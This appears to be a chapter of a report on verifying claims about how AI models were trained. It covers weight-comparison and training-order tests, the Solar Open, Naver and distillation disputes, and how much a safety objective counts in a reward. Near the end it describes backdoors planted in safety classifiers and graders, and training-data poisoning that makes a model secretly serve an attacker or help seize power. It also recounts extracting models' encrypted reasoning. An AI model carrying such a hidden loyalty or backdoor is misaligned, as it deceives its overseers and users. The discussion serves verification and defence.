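A dishonest developer can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no computation and doesn't change the output. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In many language models, each hidden unit has two rows of weights, and any shuffle has to move both together. The new test pairs the two models' units once using the first row and once using the second, then checks whether the pairings agree. It still detected the relationship when the researchers retrained any one of a model's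 32 blocks of hidden units from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

The second test has no guaranteed false-positive rate. Its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like genuine p-values, but 141 pairs are too few to confirm an error rate of one in 1,000.

Both tests require the weights of the two models being compared, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model such as Claude Opus 5. A match doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. The tests also classify a distilled model as independent, because its weights did not come from the model that generated its training data. Each test compares a model with only one possible parent at a time. A verifier can refute the claim "we trained from scratch" by finding a single parent, but could confirm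 it with these tests only by ruling out every earlier model, including unpublished ones.

### Testing for particular documents

Membership inference relies on the fact that a model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard software licence may have a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on that copy, and a list of random numbers may have a high loss even after the model has trained on it. The verifier therefore has to estimate what the loss on a document would have been if the model hadn't been trained on it.

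One solution is to compare the disputed documents with similar ones that the developer did not use. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that this works only while the comparison set stays secret, because a developer could train on it too and remove the difference. An outsider could instead use documents written after the model was trained, but may then mistake a change in topics or vocabulary for evidence of training.

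Without a good comparison set, the verifier doesn't know the test's error rate, and even a low rate can mislead. Suppose a test flags 10% of the documents a model was trained on and 1% of all others. If the developer used 100 of 10,000 disputed documents, the test will flag about 10 of those and 99 of the rest, so only about 9% of the flagged documents will have been used in training. The test will also miss about 90 of the 100 documents, so a negative result is weak evidence that a developer left out the pathogen archive. Even when an accusation is correct, a developer can sometimes answer it with a forged log, as Kong and colleagues showed.

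### Traces of training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues control the false-positive rate by using the order of the training data. Language models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the data, the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the text should not depend on where the text appeared in the run. The tester takes a sample of passages from the original run, measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the correlation between those probabilities and the passages' positions in the run.

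The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, far too weak to reveal anything about a single document. But chance correlations for unrelated models shrink as more passages are tested, and are typically about 1/√n for n passages. With 10,000 passages, about one unrelated model in six would score 0.01 or higher. With a million passages, 0.01 is ten times the typical chance correlation, and the probability that an unrelated model would score that high falls to about 1 in 10²³.

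Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 35 of them. Fine-tuning had badly damaged three of the six models that the test did not clearly detect. These three were much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 instead of about 3.

The test doesn't need the suspect model's weights. It works best if the model's service returns probabilities, but the tester can also estimate them roughly from ordinary answers. For most models, between 100,000 and 5 million tokens of queries were enough. One OLMo model needed 256 million because it was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the part of the run being tested.

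The tester needs the original model's training data in the order the model was trained on it, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that others could check its accusation. The order also has to be random, so developers who move from lower-quality to higher-quality text in phases can use the test only within a phase.

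The same test exposed a false training claim. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model often used to study training, states that its training data had no duplicates. But the test detected the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Kuditipudi and colleagues could find this error because the order of both versions was public. The test can't support an exclusion claim in the same way, because data that a developer says it never used isn't in the declared order.

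The evidence is much weaker if the tester has only text that someone may have written with the model. One method counts phrases in the text that also occur in the training data. It needed 6.4 million tokens to reach a typical p-value of 0.002, even with an unmodified Pythia model. A second method needs only a few hundred tokens, but the tester has to retrain the last part of the original run several times with the data in a different order. In experiments on very small models, this method stopped working once the suspect had fine-tuned the model on 1% as much data as the original run used.

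| Test | What the verifier needs | Risk of a false accusation | How it can miss a real link |
|---|---|---|---|
| First independence test | Both models' weights and the same architecture | Set by the verifier | Someone shuffled the hidden units |
| Second independence test | Both models' weights | Low in experiments, but not guaranteed | An untested way of disguising the weights |
| Membership inference | The document, the model's probabilities and comparable unseen text | Unknown without a good comparison set | The document left too faint a trace |
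| Training-order test | The original run's data in order, and answers from the suspect model | Set by the verifier, if the data were shuffled | Too few queries, or heavy further training |

### The Solar Open dispute

In January 2026, a dispute in South Korea showed how a simple weight comparison can go wrong. The government was paying for computing power for five teams, which had to train national AI models from scratch. Upstage led one of the teams, and its model card, *Solar Open*, describes the team's 102-billion-parameter model as "trained entirely from scratch".

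On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights. These weights, one for each of 4,096 positions, rescale the values passing through a layer. They start at 1 and usually stay positive.

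Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

It equals 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. If the numbers are as often negative as positive, unrelated lists score about 0. But if all the numbers are positive, even unrelated lists point in roughly the same direction. Consider two short lists, each with a mean of 0.5 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.05:

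a = (0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45)

b = (0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45)

Knowing whether an entry in a is high or low tells you nothing about the matching entry in b. Yet the top of the fraction is 1.00 and the bottom is 1.01, so the cosine similarity is 0.99. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 from every entry leaves

a′ = (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05)

b′ = (0.05, 0.05, −0.05, −0.05)

Now the products cancel and the similarity is exactly 0. This corrected measure is the Pearson correlation.

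For long unrelated lists with mean m and spread s, the uncorrected similarity is about m²/(m² + s²). A mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.09 give about 97%, close to the figure Ko presented as evidence of copying. Once the mean is subtracted, two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers will usually score between −0.03 and 0.03.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It adds two comparisons that the accusation lacked, one with INTELLECT-3, a model known to be fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi, an unrelated model from Microsoft.

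| Pair | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By Ko's original measure, Solar Open was more similar to Phi than to GLM-4.5-Air, the model it had supposedly copied. Corresponding layers of the two models were also hardly more alike than layers from different depths. If Solar Open had been fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, each layer would have stayed close to its original.

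### What Upstage's public session proved

Upstage responded with a public session on 2 January. Digital Today reports that its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, with about 2,000 more watching online. KoreaTechDesk reports that the records showed loss starting high and falling, while scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, rose. Kim also said that the other model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, shared only 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary. Ko apologised the next day and said he had gone public before checking his findings further.

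The session and the corrected analysis showed that the LayerNorm similarity was not evidence of copying. The curves looked like those of a model trained from random weights, but the audience had to trust that the records came from the run that produced the released model. The press reports describe a presentation with questions, and none mentions an outsider re-running a segment of the training or checking that the checkpoints led to the published weights. The log would have been stronger evidence if the developer had made a commitment to it before the dispute.

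Kim also said, correctly, that the LayerNorm weights made up about 0.0004% of Upstage's model, but added that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different from other models. That does not follow, because the accusation had not covered those other weights. KoreaTechDesk misreported the 0.0004% as the share of weights that matched.

In its correction, Sionic AI says more cautiously that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle whether one model derives from another. Both models' weights are public, so anyone could try the second test from Zhu and colleagues on the hidden units that contain most of the weights. Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 129 small networks, or experts, in each layer, so the tester would first have to work out which experts to compare.

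The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) allows a rough check of whether Upstage had enough computing power. It describes training on 19.7 trillion tokens with 480 GPUs, which eventually reached 7,200 tokens per second each. The run would take 66 days at that speed, or 119 days at the initial 4,000 tokens per second. The planned training time of three months is plausible, but this shows only that Upstage could have done the training.

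GLM-4.5-Air did influence Solar Open in a small way. Upstage used answers from it and two other models to train a program that rated question difficulty, then used the ratings to choose fine-tuning data. Upstage also generated 4.5 trillion tokens of training text with its own earlier model and other companies' open models. None of this contradicts the claim that Solar Open started from random weights, but a reader could easily take "from scratch" to mean that no other model had contributed.

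### Naver's reused encoder

Another team in the same program, Naver Cloud, did reuse weights. Its model included a vision encoder, a network that turns images into numbers the language model can process. Lee reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that the encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models. The Pearson correlation was at least 98.98%, so here the similarity remained after subtracting the mean. Naver acknowledged using the encoder, but said it had built the part of the model that handles language and reasoning entirely in-house.

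The Ministry of Science and ICT dropped Naver from the program on 15 January. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team had to initialise the weights and then form them through its own training. Naver had stated in its technical report that it used an existing open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders, so the ministry did not have to rely on a statistical test to detect the reuse.

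The rule was less clear about partial reuse. Ryu said that using outside encoders was common and that the problem was Naver's decision to freeze the weights instead of training them further. This could mean that a team would pass if it fine-tuned a borrowed encoder. But according to Lee, the ministry had said during the Solar Open dispute that reusing any pretrained weights would break the rule, and that a model counted as "from scratch" if its weights were randomly initialised and its full log and checkpoints had been verified. The ministry promised more specific standards for the next round, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

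Upstage advanced to the next round. Ryu said the ministry had confirmed from the other teams' technical reports that they met the design and training requirements. A technical report is the developer's own account, so it is weaker evidence than a replay of the log.

### The Pangu allegation

In 2025, critics alleged that Huawei's Pangu model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, and the case remains contested. As in the Solar Open dispute, a similarity between the two models' weights means little unless the critics also apply the same measure to unrelated models and to a known derivative. If Pangu and Qwen still proved unusually similar, Huawei's training log could help explain why, provided that outsiders could re-run parts of the recorded training and confirm that it led to the released weights.

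## Judging public disputes over how a model was trained

Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Most of the evidence in distillation disputes is in a provider's account records, the accused developer's files, or documents that a court or regulator can demand.

### The distillation accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) bases the accusation on internet addresses, request metadata (technical details sent with each request) and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the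 Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic said it was publishing the post "to make the evidence available", but the post describes the records without including them. None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs.

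Business Standard reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers in June. Anthropic returned to the subject on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* give the new figures. OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives OpenAI's figures.

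| Accuser and date | Accused | Reported traffic | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges, nearly 25,000 accounts | 22 April to 5 June |
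| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, over 3,500 accounts | May to July |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges | May to July |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Over 12 million exchanges | 14 days in July |
| OpenAI, September | A group whose core it links to Moonshot | 16,000 requests, over 4,000 users | 24 and 25 July |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The first works out to about 1,150 exchanges per account and the second to about 43,000. Anthropic may have counted differently or found a different group of accounts, but outsiders can't tell which.

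Alibaba denied the June accusation. According to Business Standard, it said that it does not use the outputs of proprietary models to train its own. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. After three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September, China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies use too. This second argument is about whether distillation is wrong, so it would apply even if every accusation were true. Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and often legitimate, but objects to competitors doing it without permission.

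Beijing has also made the reverse accusation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). A countercharge may expose a double standard, but it is not evidence of how the company first accused trained its model.

### Why account records can't show training

To prove that a developer distilled a rival's model, the accuser has to establish four things.

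1. A coordinated group sent the requests.
2. The developer controlled that group or bought the answers from it.
3. The developer put the answers into a training run.
4. That run produced the model in question.

Account records are good evidence that a model's outputs were collected in a coordinated way. Anthropic describes receiving variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it describes accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The 3,500 accounts it linked to Alibaba all used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning.

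The records can also support the second, though less directly. Chinese developers can't buy access to Claude from Anthropic, so their requests often pass through resellers. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have to separate the developer's traffic from everyone else's, and outsiders can't check how well they did this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

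The third and fourth happen on the developer's own machines, where the provider of the original model can't observe them. The wording of a prompt may suggest why someone sent it. Some of the DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would make convenient training data. But a company might also query a rival's model to compare it with its own, to write software, or to answer its customers.

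According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that Moonshot secretly sent users' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, nearly 300,000 times in ten days. A company could do this on a large scale without training on any of the answers, though it would still be deceiving its customers and breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic says Moonshot did train on them, but the relayed requests alone don't show it.

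The February evidence against MiniMax comes closest to linking collection with training. Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and matched the activity's timing to the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A developer collecting training data would want the newest model, but so would a reseller's customers. In September, Anthropic accused MiniMax of running a reselling business through a shell company. If that business was already operating, its customers could account for some of the switch, though they would be unlikely to send millions of similar prompts about the same few skills.

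The amount of traffic also doesn't show whether a developer trained on it. A company could collect 151 million answers and discard them, while a much smaller number can be enough to train on. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, but those 150,000 answers are more than enough for fine-tuning. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

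The Shanghai paper is better evidence of training than any account record, because the researchers reported what they did with the answers. It is one of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that Reuters reviewed. In another, an April 2025 study described in Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. This is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's denial, if the denial is read broadly. But the company may have meant only the models it releases, and a research paper doesn't show what went into those.

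A developer can also use a rival's model in training without copying any of its text. The requests that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek included tasks in which Claude scored answers against a list of criteria. If DeepSeek used those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, Claude's judgments helped set the training objective, even if the training data contained no text written by Claude. The claim "We did not train on Claude's outputs" could then be true only of the text, so a useful denial has to cover the scores too.

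The developer could support its denial with a manifest committed before training and a log that outsiders can replay. The accuser might get some evidence from the finished model by planting hidden keys, as Chan and colleagues proposed for licensed data. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the three US agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The altered answers could contain such keys. The drawback, according to the same article, is that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know.

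### Kimi K3 and the order of events

Dates can rule out some versions of an accusation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of stealing American technology, and US officials alleged that it had covertly distilled models including Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected that the officials had not justified the claim. They also objected that copyright does not protect a model's outputs, but that objection does not concern what Moonshot did.

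Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against Moonshot having trained K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but it has two weaknesses. First, some people had access to Fable before July, since Business Standard reports that Anthropic disabled it worldwide after the US government restricted it on 12 June. Second, a developer can train on another model's answers after pretraining, and those later stages took only about nine days for Olmo 3's reasoning model.

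Xian's argument also doesn't apply to older Claude models. Anthropic had already reported more than 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges in February, and most of the relayed customer requests it reported in September went to its Opus models. According to Anthropic, only one of the distillation cases in its September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, so its evidence against most of the developers it accused concerns other models.

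The dates also weaken the suggestion that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to develop K3. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* suggests that it may have, and says K3 came out on 16 July. But by OpenAI's own account, the activity behind its accusation began at a low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July. The requests at the peak came more than a week too late to affect the K3 that Moonshot launched, though they could have gone into a later version. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave neither a success rate nor the number of users linked to Moonshot. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

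Independent researchers did confirm one part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI sends customers its models' reasoning traces in encrypted form, and the operators tried to get a model to decrypt them. In early July, the researchers passed encrypted traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote them out in plain text. The attack stopped working after the companies responded to the researchers' report. The experiment shows that outsiders could extract hidden reasoning at the time, but not who did so or what they used it for.

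### DeepSeek's costs and what Nature checked

DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million comes from its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024. The company multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the report, the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Much of the surprise at the figure came from people who mistook it for the whole cost of developing the model.

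An outsider can check whether the reported GPU hours are plausible. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing that by the 2.664 million GPU hours reported for that stage gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly 35% of an H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. That is realistic, especially since DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. As with Solar Open, the calculation shows only that the declared run was possible. It can't reveal failed runs, work on other chips or payments for data.

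The US agencies say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes the cost of data acquired through malicious distillation. The figure does exclude data costs, since DeepSeek counted only GPU time, but that doesn't show whether V3 was trained on distilled data. According to The Next Web, the agencies date DeepSeek's campaigns from late 2024, and V3 came out that December. Unless the campaigns began well before V3 was finished, they could have influenced only its final stages or later models. The traffic that Anthropic reported for July 2026 came far too late to have influenced V3.

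In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3, after review by outside experts. The company put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, or 147,000 GPU hours at the same price of $2 an hour. This doesn't include the cost of V3.

The reviewers asked for more detail about the training data and safety, and raised the suspicion that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not copied reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that the web pages used for V3 included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text deliberately. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on examples from OpenAI's models. He thought DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them, because other laboratories had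 got good results when they tried to replicate it.

Replication shows that copying was unnecessary, which makes DeepSeek's account more believable but doesn't show what the company did. Peer reviewers can judge whether a paper describes its method clearly and whether the experiments support the conclusions, but they don't normally audit a company's invoices, search its full training data or replay its log. DeepSeek's claims about cost and distillation therefore remain unverified, even though reviewers have questioned them.

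DeepSeek's explanation also accounts for why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, a popular piece of evidence that users noticed in late 2024. A model might do this if it was trained either on answers bought or harvested from OpenAI or on web pages where people had posted ChatGPT's answers.

### Claims tested by regulators and courts

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand a company's internal documents when it investigates false advertising. In December 2024, it brought a case against IntelliVision, a facial recognition software maker that said it had trained its system on millions of faces. The commission alleged that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. With enough variants, a developer could truthfully report millions of images, but not millions of different people.

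The commission's case against Workado followed in April 2025. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate and trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The commission alleged that the underlying model had been trained only to classify academic writing effectively, and cited a test in which the tool was 53% accurate on general text. This test of the finished product supported the allegation about its training data, since a detector trained mainly on academic text would probably do badly on other kinds of writing.

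Both companies settled without admitting or denying the main allegations, so no court tested the commission's account of their training data. Both disputes were also about what the data included. Counting the people in the dataset may be enough to disprove "we trained on millions of faces". A claim that the data left something out, such as a rival's outputs, would be much harder to check.

Lawsuits can bring out more detail because each side can demand documents and question the other's employees under oath. In a case that a group of authors brought against Anthropic, this process revealed facts that questioning Claude could not have established. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had bought and scanned millions of printed books. It kept the files in a central library and chose some of them for training.

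Elon Musk cited the case in reply to Anthropic's February accusations, saying that the company had stolen training data and paid "multi-billion-dollar settlements". The settlement was for $1.5 billion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude* describes it as following the use of around 500,000 books for training. But in June 2025 the judge ruled that training on the authors' books was lawful, and that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore concerned how Anthropic had acquired the books, and it does not establish that Anthropic trained a particular Claude model on each of them.

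Disclosure in a lawsuit gives strong evidence because employees risk punishment if they lie or destroy records. But someone must have grounds to sue, and the court will order the parties to hand over only what is relevant to the case. Much of what they hand over stays confidential. If Anthropic sued DeepSeek in the United States, it could ask for DeepSeek's training data, but a US court might struggle to enforce an order to produce it against a company that keeps its records in China.

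### How to approach a new dispute

A reader who meets a new accusation can work through three questions.

1. **What type of claim is it?** "They collected our outputs", "they trained on our outputs" and "they started from our weights" are different claims. Evidence for one may say nothing about the others. The claim should also name the model and the period, so that the dates can be checked.
2. **Who holds the records that would settle it?** A provider has account records, while the developer has the training data and log. If the party with the decisive records has not shown them, ask whether anyone independent has seen them or could compel their release.
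3. **What would an innocent explanation predict?** If it predicts the same evidence, that evidence can't help decide the matter. Solar Open's similarity to GLM-4.5-Air failed this test because an unrelated model scored even higher.

For example, a report of 30 October 2026 alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because this claim is about training, the two developers' data and logs are the decisive records. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), the allegations rely largely on anonymous sources and statements from US providers, with no public technical evidence. If OpenAI published its account records, they could show that the two companies had collected Astra's answers. But the companies would also generate heavy traffic if they were only testing Astra or using it to serve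 customers, so OpenAI would still need evidence from the training data or the new models.

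## Confirming that a claimed safety objective was used

A company that suspects a rival of distillation can at least search its own account records. Outsiders have nothing comparable for a safety objective, because the graders and reward records stay inside the developer. To check the claim "we trained this model to follow our published principles", a verifier has to break it into smaller claims about the training:

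1. The developer used the published text, in a stated version.
2. It made training examples from that text.
3. It gave the grader instructions that match the text.
4. Its reward code turned the grader's scores into rewards in the way it describes.
5. It gave this grader enough weight to matter beside the others.
6. The examples and the grader affected a substantial share of the updates.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

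Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, a document of about 20,000 words that describes the values it wants its models to have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including material for learning the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. In *Scaling Laws* (2026), Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell discuss using the constitution in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. These accounts cover the constitution's text and outline the examples and grading, but they omit the grader's instructions, the reward code, the weight of each grader and the share of updates affected.

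In *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its former safety targets, Anthropic says it may also train on unpublished guidelines and human preference labels, provided they are in line with the public constitution. It plans to publish each new version of the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it, so people may use a model for up to three months before they can read its principles. Some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. The developer therefore has to name a model and a version of the text in its claim, and could fix that version by publishing its hash before training.

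OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants, with sample prompts and answers, but not the exact training recipe or every internal policy distinction. The Spec usually describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for zero to three months ahead, and the company warns that training may lag behind it. A model may therefore not have been trained on a rule in the current Spec, whereas at Anthropic the public text can lag behind the training.

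Behavioural tests can't fill these gaps. OpenAI measured several models' compliance with the Spec and got 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. But the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, so GPT-4o scored 72% against a version that didn't exist when it was trained. A model can comply with most of a document without being trained on it, since many of the rules describe what any developer would want.

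For a time, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the constitution. In October 2026 it reported that it no longer ran this review routinely, because the review had found nothing that its other checks had missed. A recent repeat on a sample of training data flagged nothing. This is useful evidence against large mistakes, but Anthropic ran the review itself and looked only for conflicts that Claude could detect. Data unrelated to the constitution would presumably have passed too, so a clean result doesn't show how much the constitution influenced the training.

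### How much an objective counts

A developer can use a safety objective and still give it almost no influence. Consider an invented example in which three independent graders score every attempt, and the reward is

0.7 × task score + 0.2 × principles score + 0.1 × style score

The principles have a fifth of the total weight in the reward, but their influence on training also depends on how much the grader's scores vary between attempts at the same task. Reinforcement learning compares those attempts with one another, so a grader that gives them all the same score raises or lowers every reward equally and has no effect on the comparison.

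| Grader | Weight | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Weight × spread | Share of the variance in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 99.4% |
| Principles | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| Style | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.3% |

Because the graders are independent, their variances add. The total is 0.35² + 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.1233, and the principles grader contributes 0.0004 of it, or about 0.3%. European rules require developers to state what they optimized a model for, and "task success, our principles and good style" would be a true but badly misleading answer here.

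The code that combines the scores matters as much as the weights. If the developer first rescaled each grader's scores to have the same spread, the principles grader's share would rise from 0.3% to about 7%, even with the weights unchanged.

A grader can also matter more than its small share of the variance suggests. The principles grader's spread of 0.1 could come from small differences between ordinary answers, or from scores of 0 for nearly every answer and −10 for one in 10,000, such as an answer that helps someone build a weapon. With a weight of 0.2, that penalty takes 2 points off the reward, nearly six times the weighted spread of the task grader, so it would almost always decide the outcome. A developer with a strict rule against such answers would want a grader like this, and could in principle prove that it applied the penalty every time.

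The verifier should therefore ask for the variance shares separately for each type of task, and for the share of all attempts that the principles grader scored. Fine-tuning on sample conversations involves no reward, so for that stage the verifier needs the number of examples made from the principles and how often the developer repeated them. There is no natural threshold above which an objective counts as "used", so a meaningful claim has to include numbers that the verifier can check.

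### Who trained the grader

If the grader is a short program, such as one that runs tests on code, the verifier can read it and know what it rewards. A grader for broad principles is more likely to be a language model. *Claude's Constitution* explains the method Anthropic adopted in 2023, in which an AI model evaluates outputs against a list of principles. The instructions to such a grader don't fully determine its scores. Two models told to reward honest answers may score a tactful half-truth differently because their training gave them different standards of honesty.

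To know what the grader rewarded, the verifier would have to check how the developer trained it. That training may have relied on another learned grader, or on rankings by an earlier version of the same model, whose training would also need checking. A hash of the grader's weights shows which grader the developer used, but the verifier would still have to make all of these checks.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens text for dangerous content. The classifier lost so little robustness that adversarial testing could miss the change. A grader with a similar backdoor might give high scores to any answer containing a certain phrase, even though its instructions looked correct.

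Sometimes the training signal comes from human judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that crowd workers help improve the company's models through tasks such as choosing between answers. The verifier would then need the workers' instructions and a sample of their choices.

The verifier can also avoid most of the regress by checking the scores the grader gave. A grader affects training only through its scores, and a complete log contains every attempt with its score, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the grader would behave on all possible inputs. It can have people or another developer's model score a sample of logged attempts under the same instructions, then investigate the disagreements. This takes much less work than auditing several generations of models. It works less well for rare errors, which a sample may miss, and for errors that both graders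 share, which are a real possibility when developers train models on one another's outputs.

### Competing and hidden objectives

The claim "we trained this model to follow our principles" also implies that training included no conflicting objective. The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's Model Spec makes part of this explicit by committing the company to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. A developer could publish its principles grader in full and leave out a second grader that rewards answers likely to bring users back. An extra objective can also enter by accident, as when graders scored reasoning traces that the developer had meant to keep from them.

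Someone may also add an objective without the developer's knowledge, so the developer could make a false claim about training in good faith. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons the training data so that an advanced model secretly serves the attacker and later helps them seize power. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an intentionally instilled, undisclosed orientation towards advancing a particular actor's interests. That actor, the principal, might be a state, a company or one of the developer's own executives.

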